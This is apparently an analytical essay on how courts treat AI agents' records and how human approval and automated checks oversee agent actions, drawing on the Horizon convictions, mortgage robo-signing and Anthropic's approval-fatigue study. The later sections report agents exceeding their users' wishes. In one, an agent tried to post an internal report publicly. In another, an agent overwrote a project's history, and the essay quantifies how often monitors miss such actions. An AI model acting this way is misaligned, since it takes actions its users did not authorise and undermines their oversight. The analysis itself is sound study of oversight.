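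Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asks whether anyone can test machine output at trial, after the judge has admitted it, if there is no expert to cross-examine. Under the redraft, a party could bring an expert to satisfy the judge and then show the jury only the output. The committee concedes that this is a concern, but suggests that the other side could introduce contrary data or the system's inconsistent results, and that judges could tell juries not to assume a machine is right. Requiring the same expert to appear before the jury would be a simpler but more expensive safeguard.

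Much of what agents write would also fall outside Rule 707, which applies only to output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. "This face matches with 97% probability" qualifies, but "I compared three suppliers" and "the owner told me to" are ordinary reports of fact. An agent's account of its own conduct is therefore neither hearsay under the present definition nor covered by the rule.

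### The October 2026 meeting

PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May* reports that the committee scheduled its autumn meeting for 15 October in Boston, with a symposium that month on Rule 707 and a separate draft about deepfakes. The rulemaking appears to have stalled. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" it, amid worries about the burden on litigators and how to define AI. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee's parent body next meets on 5 January 2027.

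The deepfake draft, Rule 901(c), covers forged evidence, not genuine machine output that may be wrong. A party who alleges that AI fabricated a recording would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the recording would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. A party could not force its opponent to meet that standard for every video merely by alleging fabrication.

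In May the committee preferred to keep this draft in reserve because courts had seen few cases. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges in a survey, about 1.6%, had faced a deepfake challenge. It also reports warnings from OpenAI and Meta that the problem could grow. The survey figure excludes forgeries that nobody challenged. Signed receipts and timestamps would help an honest party under this rule, since they can show that a document existed before the dispute began.

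### The English presumption that computers work

England once required proof that a computer was working properly before its output could be used as evidence, but later dropped the requirement. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred a computer-produced document as evidence of any fact stated in it unless the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for believing the statement was inaccurate because of improper use of the computer. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the time, or that any fault had not affected the document.

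In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills had been working. The witness had to know how the system normally behaved but didn't need to be a computer expert.

Prosecutors still disliked the rule. GRIP's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence* recounts that in 1995 the Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, wrote about it to the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms. According to the Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, the Post Office complained that cases might fail on technical requirements alone. The Commission recommended repeal in 1997, partly because it thought most computer errors are either obvious at once or result from somebody entering wrong data, and section 69 did little about data entry errors.

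Since the repeal took effect in 2000, the courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises this as "the computer is always right" unless shown otherwise. If the accused shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was working.

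Under section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, if the accuracy of a machine's statement depends on information a person supplied, the prosecution must prove that the information was accurate. The presumption then covers how the machine processed it.

### The Horizon convictions

At about the time of the repeal, the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by the company that became Fujitsu Services. Horizon showed shortfalls in the accounts of subpostmasters, the mostly self-employed people who run local branches. According to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, on evidence from a computer that was not working properly.

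In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison. Her defence had a computer expert but could not get all the Horizon data it wanted. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls rebutting the presumption that a computer works correctly "unreasonably difficult bordering on oppressive". A subpostmaster could see that the total was wrong, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of known faults.

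In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The prosecution had therefore relied on a log that Fujitsu could edit. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

The presumption can also lead courts to misjudge probability. Suppose a system produces 100,000 branch accounts and gets 99.9% of them right, but shows a false shortfall in the other 100. Suppose also that thieves have taken money from another 100 branches. The system then reports 200 shortfalls, and half of them are false, even though almost all its accounts are right. The court needs to know how often reported shortfalls are false, and the presumption does not provide that figure.

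Restoring section 69 might not have prevented the convictions. Many subpostmasters pleaded guilty, so no court examined the computer evidence against them. At Misra's trial, the prosecution called a Fujitsu engineer, but in 2013 a lawyer advising the Post Office concluded that the engineer had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. Having someone testify about a computer system protects the accused only if the defence has enough access to catch what the witness leaves out.

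### Attempts at reform since 2025

Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose, how hard it was to rebut, and what should replace it. Any reform would cover evidence generated by software, including AI, accounting programs like Horizon, and automated fraud detection. It would exclude breathalyser readings and material that a device merely captures or records, such as photographs and text messages between people.

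PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, replied that section 69 and the presumption were both outdated. Jo Hamilton, a former subpostmistress whose conviction the Court of Appeal quashed, told Computer Weekly that the prosecution should have to prove that the computer was working. The ministry cautioned that proving every device works could slow many cases.

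The government has not published a full response. In September 2026 the ministry was still saying on its page that it would publish a summary of the replies "in due course". Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, said in March that he thought the subject had gone into the "too hard to deal with" category.

Members of the House of Lords had meanwhile tried to reinstate section 69 through an amendment in February 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). A more carefully designed replacement in March would have removed the presumption and let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This would address most of the ministry's concern about delay, because undisputed evidence from speed cameras and phone records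 would need no proof. But an accused person without access to the system might struggle to make a reasonable challenge. Baroness Kidron, who supported the amendment, raised the same difficulty about whatever process the government chose, according to Parallel Parliament.

Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner, told the Lords that, according to what the minister had written to him, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He observed that criminal courts in those countries still functioned. He also understood that the minister preferred to act through the rules of criminal procedure. The amendment's sponsor withdrew it, as Parallel Parliament records.

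The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* record that it approved changes meant to promote compliance with section 129 and a related section on business documents, and that ministers were to discuss them with the peers. The committee also worried about "potentially severe consequences" if someone had to prove in every case that a computer worked. The changes do not appear to have reached the next set of rules. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made in June and mostly in force since October, leave the part on hearsay as it was, and the presumption remains the law.

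The Post Office is still defending convictions that rest on old software. In March 2026 the first case involving Capture, a program that branches used before Horizon, was going to the Court of Appeal. Beamish told the Lords that the Post Office was opposing the appeal, although the convicted woman had died and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

### What each rule requires before the output counts

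| Rule | What the party relying on the output must show | Who has to answer questions about it |
|---|---|---|
| US, expert testimony (Rule 702) | The method is reliable and the expert applied it reliably | The expert |
| US, lay operator | Enough for a jury to find the output authentic | The operator, who may not know how the system works |
| US, certificate (Rule 902(13)) | A qualified person's signed statement, with notice | Usually nobody |
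| US, forensic report signed for a criminal trial | The report's ordinary requirements, plus the signer's presence if the defendant insists | The signer |
| US, redrafted Rule 707 (not in force) | The same reliability as for an expert, with notice | Ordinarily an expert, before the judge |
| England, 1984 to 2000 (section 69) | The computer was working properly, or its faults did not matter | Someone familiar with the system, unless a certificate was enough |
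| England since 2000 | Nothing about the computer, until the accused shows a possible fault | Nobody, until then |
| England, March 2026 amendment (withdrawn) | Reliability, if someone reasonably challenges it | Left to rules of court |

In the bakery owner's case, an American prosecutor could use a certificate to authenticate the log. The hearsay rule would probably not keep out the agent's sentence, and Rule 707 would not apply even if it were in force. The owner's lawyer would have to persuade the judge that the entry was too unreliable or misleading to put before a jury.

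An English court would start by presuming that the computer was operating correctly, but that does little to show that a language model's entry is accurate. The agent might have mistaken a line in a supplier's email for an instruction from the owner even though the server, the program and the model all ran as designed. The owner's lawyer would do better to invoke section 129, because the entry depends on what the owner supposedly told the agent. The prosecutor would then have to produce the owner's original message rather than rely on the agent's summary of it.

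## Who witnesses a decision that takes effect before anyone looks

In the bakery owner's case, an English court could insist on seeing the owner's original message, because the dispute was about something the owner supposedly said. Most of an agent's decisions involve no such message. The agent chooses a mill, agrees a price and places the order, and the owner finds out when the delivery van arrives. Whether anyone can testify about the decision depends on how the owner chose to supervise the agent.

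### What each kind of supervisor could testify to

An owner can approve each action before it takes effect, set limits in advance, review a sample of finished orders, or leave the checking to another program. Many owners will combine these, but the table shows how each would apply separately to order 81 (twelve sacks of flour at 420 euros).

| Arrangement | What the owner observed | What the owner could honestly tell a court |
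|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | A request on a screen | "I saw an order for twelve sacks at 420 euros and approved it" |
| Sets limits in advance | The limits | "I allowed flour orders of up to 500 euros until 30 June" |
| Reviews a sample afterwards | Records of some past orders | "In July I read 20 of the 200 orders, and those 20 looked right" |
| Leaves it to a machine | Nothing about the order | "I installed a checking program that had done well in tests" |

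Only the owner who approves each action knows about order 81 before it takes effect, and even that owner sees only what the agent put on the screen. If the agent writes "cheapest of three quotes" in the request, the owner can testify that it made the claim, but not that the claim was true. An owner who signed a grant can testify fully to its limits, but not to whether this order was sensible. An owner who reads a sample of the records relies on whoever kept them, and may never have opened the one for order 81.

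Individual approval therefore seems the best arrangement for anyone who wants a human witness, but only if the person reads what they approve.

### Affidavits that nobody had read

In many US states, a lender needs a court judgment to take the home of a borrower who has stopped paying. To win without a trial, the lender files an affidavit, a sworn written statement of facts the signer knows personally. In 2010 it emerged that employees of large mortgage companies had been signing these affidavits by the thousand without knowing whether they were true, a practice known as robo-signing.

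Jeffrey Stephan, who led a team of 14 at GMAC Mortgage, signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month. The Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010) records how he did it:

1. Outside lawyers wrote the affidavit and filled in the amounts.
2. Stephan's staff printed it and stamped his name on it. They did not check whether it was accurate.
3. Stephan compared the main figures with his computer screen. He also looked at the borrower's name and at whether he had authority to sign for that lender.
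4. He signed without reading every paragraph or inspecting the attached documents.
5. His staff took the paper to a notary. Stephan did not go with them.

Stephan agreed, when questioned by a lawyer, that he did not know whether anything apart from the figures and the due date was true. He estimated that he spent five to ten minutes on each affidavit, but he also said that about 400 documents arrived each day, which would leave 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day.

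Other companies worked in much the same way. ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal* quotes an employee of OneWest Bank who spent "not more than 30 seconds" on each document. A Chase employee said she had no personal knowledge of what she signed, but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

GMAC replied that the affidavits were factually accurate. In a statement reproduced in National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer*, it described the problem as a procedural error involving notaries and personal knowledge. This was partly true. The Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS's *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011) examined about 2,800 files at 14 companies and found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their loans. But it also found foreclosures that should have stopped, including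 some where the borrower had the legal protection given to members of the armed forces, had just filed for bankruptcy, or was keeping up payments under a trial agreement.

These exceptions are the reason for requiring a witness. If most borrowers are behind, someone who signs everything will usually sign a true statement. But that person signs the wrong files as readily as the right ones, so the signature doesn't help a judge tell them apart. Stephan did compare the figures with his screen, so his signature was some evidence about them, but it was practically no evidence about the rest.

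Stephan's affidavit against Nicolle Bradbury, a homeowner in Maine, had a factual error as well as a procedural one. He stated that true copies of her loan documents were attached, but an agreement that had changed the terms of the loan was missing. In *Federal National Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury* (2011), Maine's highest court called the affidavit "a disturbing example of a reprehensible practice". It nevertheless upheld the lower court's decision to order only the payment of $23,779.36 in legal costs, without considering whether anyone was in contempt of court. Justice Levy, who dissented, noted that a Florida court had already penalised GMAC for the same practice in 2006. He added that the practice is so easy to get away with because a judge can watch a live witness being questioned, but a careless person's affidavit looks just like a careful person's.

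When an agent's log entry reads "approved by owner, 10:42", a signature can prove which key approved the order, and a countersigned log can prove when, but neither shows that the owner read it.

### How often people approve without reading

Software that constantly asks for permission can lead users to approve requests without reading them. Anthropic's Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs computer code, originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026, the company reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of these prompts. It used the term "approval fatigue" to describe how people stop paying attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

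A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of commands if only one in 1,000 were dangerous. Two other figures suggest more strongly that they have. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. And 62% of users had at some point switched off the prompts or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

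To find out whether people read what they approve, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. At some point in each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to an automated check that it sells as part of Claude Code.

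The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, people and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's results did not change.

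Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it was testing its own product and published the results to explain why it was replacing the prompts. The testers had little reason to be careful, because the code was not theirs and they were paid either way. A developer protecting a company's customer database would probably do better than 13.6%, at least for the first few prompts. The test also used a single, obviously dangerous command per session, and the check may do worse on commands whose danger depends on the circumstances. In an earlier Anthropic evaluation, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

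Anthropic reports that, among sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. These figures are harder to interpret because users chose which mode to work in, perhaps differently for different kinds of work, and because an AI model did the grading.

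Even with these reservations, the fall from 17% to 5% should worry anyone who relies on individual approval, because it suggests that each additional request makes the others less useful. The bakery owner might do better to approve one purchasing plan a month than to approve every sack. Users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that people read a request when it is rare and there is something to decide, although a user may reject a plan as a matter of preference and still miss a danger in it.

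Anthropic has instead removed most of the requests. Its automated check became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans in August, and in October the company announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Experts reviewing an AI system's suggestions

Besides boredom, trust in a machine's suggestions can make people miss errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made 12 of the last 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%.

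These specialists gave too much weight to the machine's opinion even though they were doing their own job with the scan in front of them, so neither indifference nor a lack of information explains the result. The experiment may have encouraged them to trust the machine by starting with ten correct suggestions, but a good agent would earn trust in the same way.

Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. The study didn't involve AI, but a person who reviews a reliable agent faces the same difficulty, since nearly everything they look at is fine.

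Together these results imply that people trust an accurate system more and so notice fewer of its failures. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the accuracy-trust paradox. Replacing a mediocre purchasing agent with an excellent one would reduce the number of bad orders, but the owner would probably catch a smaller share of those that remained.

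### How many decisions a reviewer has to read

If reading every request wears people out, the owner could instead read a random sample of orders when there is time to concentrate. The difficulty is the number of orders this takes. Let p be the share of decisions that are wrong and d the chance that the reviewer notices an error in a decision they read. The chance of noticing at least one error in n randomly chosen decisions is

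1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n must be about 3 / (p × d). This is the rule that applied to the agent's 300 clean trials, adjusted for errors that the reviewer reads but misses. The table assumes that one decision in 1,000 is wrong and that each decision takes two minutes to read.

| Share of errors the reviewer notices | Decisions to read for a 95% chance of noticing one | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
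| 100% | about 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 70%, as in the luggage experiment with rare targets | about 4,300 | 143 hours |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test | about 22,000 | 733 hours |
| 5%, as in the later part of long sessions | about 60,000 | 2,000 hours |

Someone who reads records at a quiet desk may notice much more than 13.6% of errors, so that row is an illustration, not a forecast. But few companies know what share of errors their reviewers notice. Even if one decision in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who notices 13.6% of errors has about a two-in-three chance of finding nothing wrong in 3,000 decisions. The company might then mistakenly think it has shown the agent to be very reliable.

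A company can measure d by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewer reports. Airports test security staff this way by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Planting errors also makes errors less rare, and reviewers who expect to find something look harder. The planted errors must resemble real ones, because a reviewer who spots every order for 5,000 sacks may still miss an order for the right quantity at the wrong price.

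Even a perfect reviewer would be little help to a small business. A bakery whose agent places 200 orders a year would need 15 years to accumulate 3,000, and by then it would have replaced the agent many times. A bank whose agents write 100,000 reports a month could easily find 3,000 to read.

The reviewer can save time by choosing where to look. If orders from new suppliers are wrong one time in 100, a perfect reviewer needs to read only about 300 of them to be likely to find an error. But a sample chosen this way doesn't show how often the agent is wrong overall. The regulators who examined the mortgage companies chose some files because of complaints or high local foreclosure rates and others by judgement, and said they could not reliably estimate from their review how many foreclosures were wrongful.

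Companies that review themselves may also look in the wrong places. According to testimony to the House Financial Services Committee, the mortgage companies' own audits and self-assessments missed specific weaknesses in their procedures. For example, an audit that only checks whether every affidavit is signed would not catch a robo-signer.

### Why later review suits only decisions that someone can undo

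A reviewer who reads a share s of all decisions, chosen at random, catches any particular wrong decision with probability s × d. On average, the number of wrong decisions up to and including the first one caught is therefore

1 / (s × d)

If the owner reads one order in 20 and never misses an error, the agent makes 20 wrong orders on average before the owner finds one. If the owner notices only 13.6% of the errors in the orders they read, the average is 147.

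Once the owner has found an error, they may be able to search the records for others like it and correct them all. If the agent has been paying for premium flour instead of the cheapest, the owner can ask for refunds and change its instructions. In such cases, the owner can compare the expense of late discovery with the cost of reading more orders.

Reviewing a decision afterward doesn't work if nobody can reverse it. Anthropic describes an agent in its own offices that could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automated check stopped it. If a reviewer had found the page a week later, deleting it would not have recalled the copies other people had made. Similarly, a court that cancels a wrongful foreclosure can't give a family back the year they spent living somewhere else.

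Many decisions are reversible only for a time. The supplier may take back sealed sacks of flour within a week, but not flour that has been baked. A review is useful only if it happens before then, so a monthly sample is too late for a decision that becomes final after a week. The owner can extend the time by building in a delay. For example, the agent could place unusual orders at noon and the supplier could agree not to ship them until the next morning, so that the owner has an evening to cancel. The owner can then see an order before it takes effect without having to approve every one. However, if the owner doesn't look, the order goes ahead without a witness.

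Compensation is sometimes enough when a decision can't be reversed. A supplier that shipped flour because it relied on a false claim may be content with money. But somebody has to prove the loss and somebody has to pay, and the people who lose most from a wrong decision may not know that software made it.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still give their side, contest the decision, and demand that a human intervene.

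A company might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. EU data protection authorities rejected this in their 2018 guidelines, which say that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An employee who signed as Stephan did would not meet that standard.

The Court of Justice of the EU closed another gap in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would have had to answer for the automated part,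 since SCHUFA had not refused the loan and the bank had not calculated the score.

Under the judgment, the test is what determines the result, not who formally announces it, and that is the right test for an agent's work too. If the flour supplier's clerk refuses credit to everyone an agent rates as risky, the agent has in effect decided. But Article 22 protects only individuals, so a bakery that is a limited company cannot rely on it, though a baker who trades in their own name may be able to.

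The right to human intervention usually leads to a review after the decision, when the person affected complains. This review can be better than random sampling, since that person often knows what the software got wrong, but the employee who does it still witnesses only the file.

The EU's AI Act covers supervision while a system is running. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's suggestions. Companies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must retain the automatic logs they control for at least six months.

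None of this requires a person to look at each decision before it takes effect, and the article sets no minimum for how many errors the overseer must catch. It comes closest to requiring a witness for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces in a crowd. The user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

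Two reviewers are also less than twice as good as one. If each independently notices 13.6% of errors, together they notice

1 − (1 − 0.136)² ≈ 25%

and they notice fewer if the same blurred photograph misleads both.

These duties do not apply yet. The amending regulation, which EUR-Lex published in July 2026, applies them from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Only one, on quality management, had come out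 by that update. An agent that only buys flour is unlikely to count as high-risk.

The United Kingdom relaxed its rules with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act replaced Article 22, which the UK had kept after leaving the EU, with provisions that generally allow companies to make significant decisions by software alone. Companies must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention, and contest the result. The stricter approach remains for decisions that use sensitive information, such as data about health or religion. The Act also treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. An empty approval therefore doesn't count as involvement, but the Act leaves courts and regulators to work out how much reading is meaningful.

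Little in either system would apply to order 81. Data protection law protects people about whom software makes decisions, and the AI Act concentrates on uses that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. A supplier that receives a false claim from a bakery's agent has to rely on contract law, the law of fraud, or whatever the owner has agreed to guarantee.

### Whether a machine checker can be a witness

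If people miss most errors and a program catches most of them, requiring a human witness may seem unreasonable. Of the three things expected of a witness (independence, observation and accountability), a checking program is strongest on observation. It can examine every order as the agent places it, compare the price with the quotes on file, and record what it found. After 50 orders, it still checks each one as thoroughly as the first.

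Engineers already use the term "witnesses" for the servers that countersign transparency logs, although no person looks at the entries. An independent company could run a program that checks orders and signs a similarly narrow statement, such as "At 10:42 the agent ordered twelve sacks at 420 euros, and this was the lowest of the three quotes on file".

A checker that uses the same AI model as the agent may make the same mistakes, and using a different model helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The study used test questions, not checks on an agent's orders,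 but its results suggest that a second company's model doesn't provide a fully independent opinion.

The checker may also share the agent's sources. Suppose it misses 11% of wrong orders, the rate at which Anthropic's check missed dangerous commands. Now suppose that half of the agent's wrong orders come from misleading web pages, and that the checker reads the same pages and always believes them. It then misses

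0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 11% = 55.5%

of wrong orders, five times as many as its test results suggest. This is the problem that He and Yu's rule about records addresses, since two records with a common source do not count as independent. The checker would do better with information that the agent never handled, such as prices that it requests from the mills itself.

Human reviewers can also miss the same things as an automated check. In Anthropic's test, people refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If they and the check had failed independently, people would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands the check missed, but they refused only six. The commands that got past the check were apparently harder for people too. Adding a tired person to a machine therefore provides less protection than you would expect from their separate figures.

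Accountability is the remaining difficulty, because a program loses nothing when it is wrong. But a company can accept liability for what its program signs, and this need not cost much. Suppose a bank checks 10,000 flour orders a year, each worth 420 euros, and promises to refund any wrong order it passes. If one order in 1,000 is wrong and the checker misses 11% of those, the bank would refund about 1.1 orders a year, which comes to roughly 5 cents per order checked. If shared sources raise the miss rate to 55.5%, the cost is about 23 cents. Because the bank would pay the difference, it would have a strong reason to find out which miss rate was right.

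The strongest candidate for a machine witness is therefore a checker that gets its information separately from the agent and is run by an independent company that pays when the checker is wrong. For a narrow fact such as the lowest quote on file, it would be a better witness than an owner who presses "approve" without reading. Its signature would be evidence because wrong orders would usually lack it, and if a wrong order did carry it, the supplier would know whom to pursue.

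A machine is a much weaker witness to what the owner wanted. Anthropic found that in most of the real cases its check missed, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change. The agent took this as permission to overwrite the project's history, and the check accepted it. A supplier that needs to know whether the owner wanted an unusual order should ask the owner, but rarely enough that the owner still reads the question.
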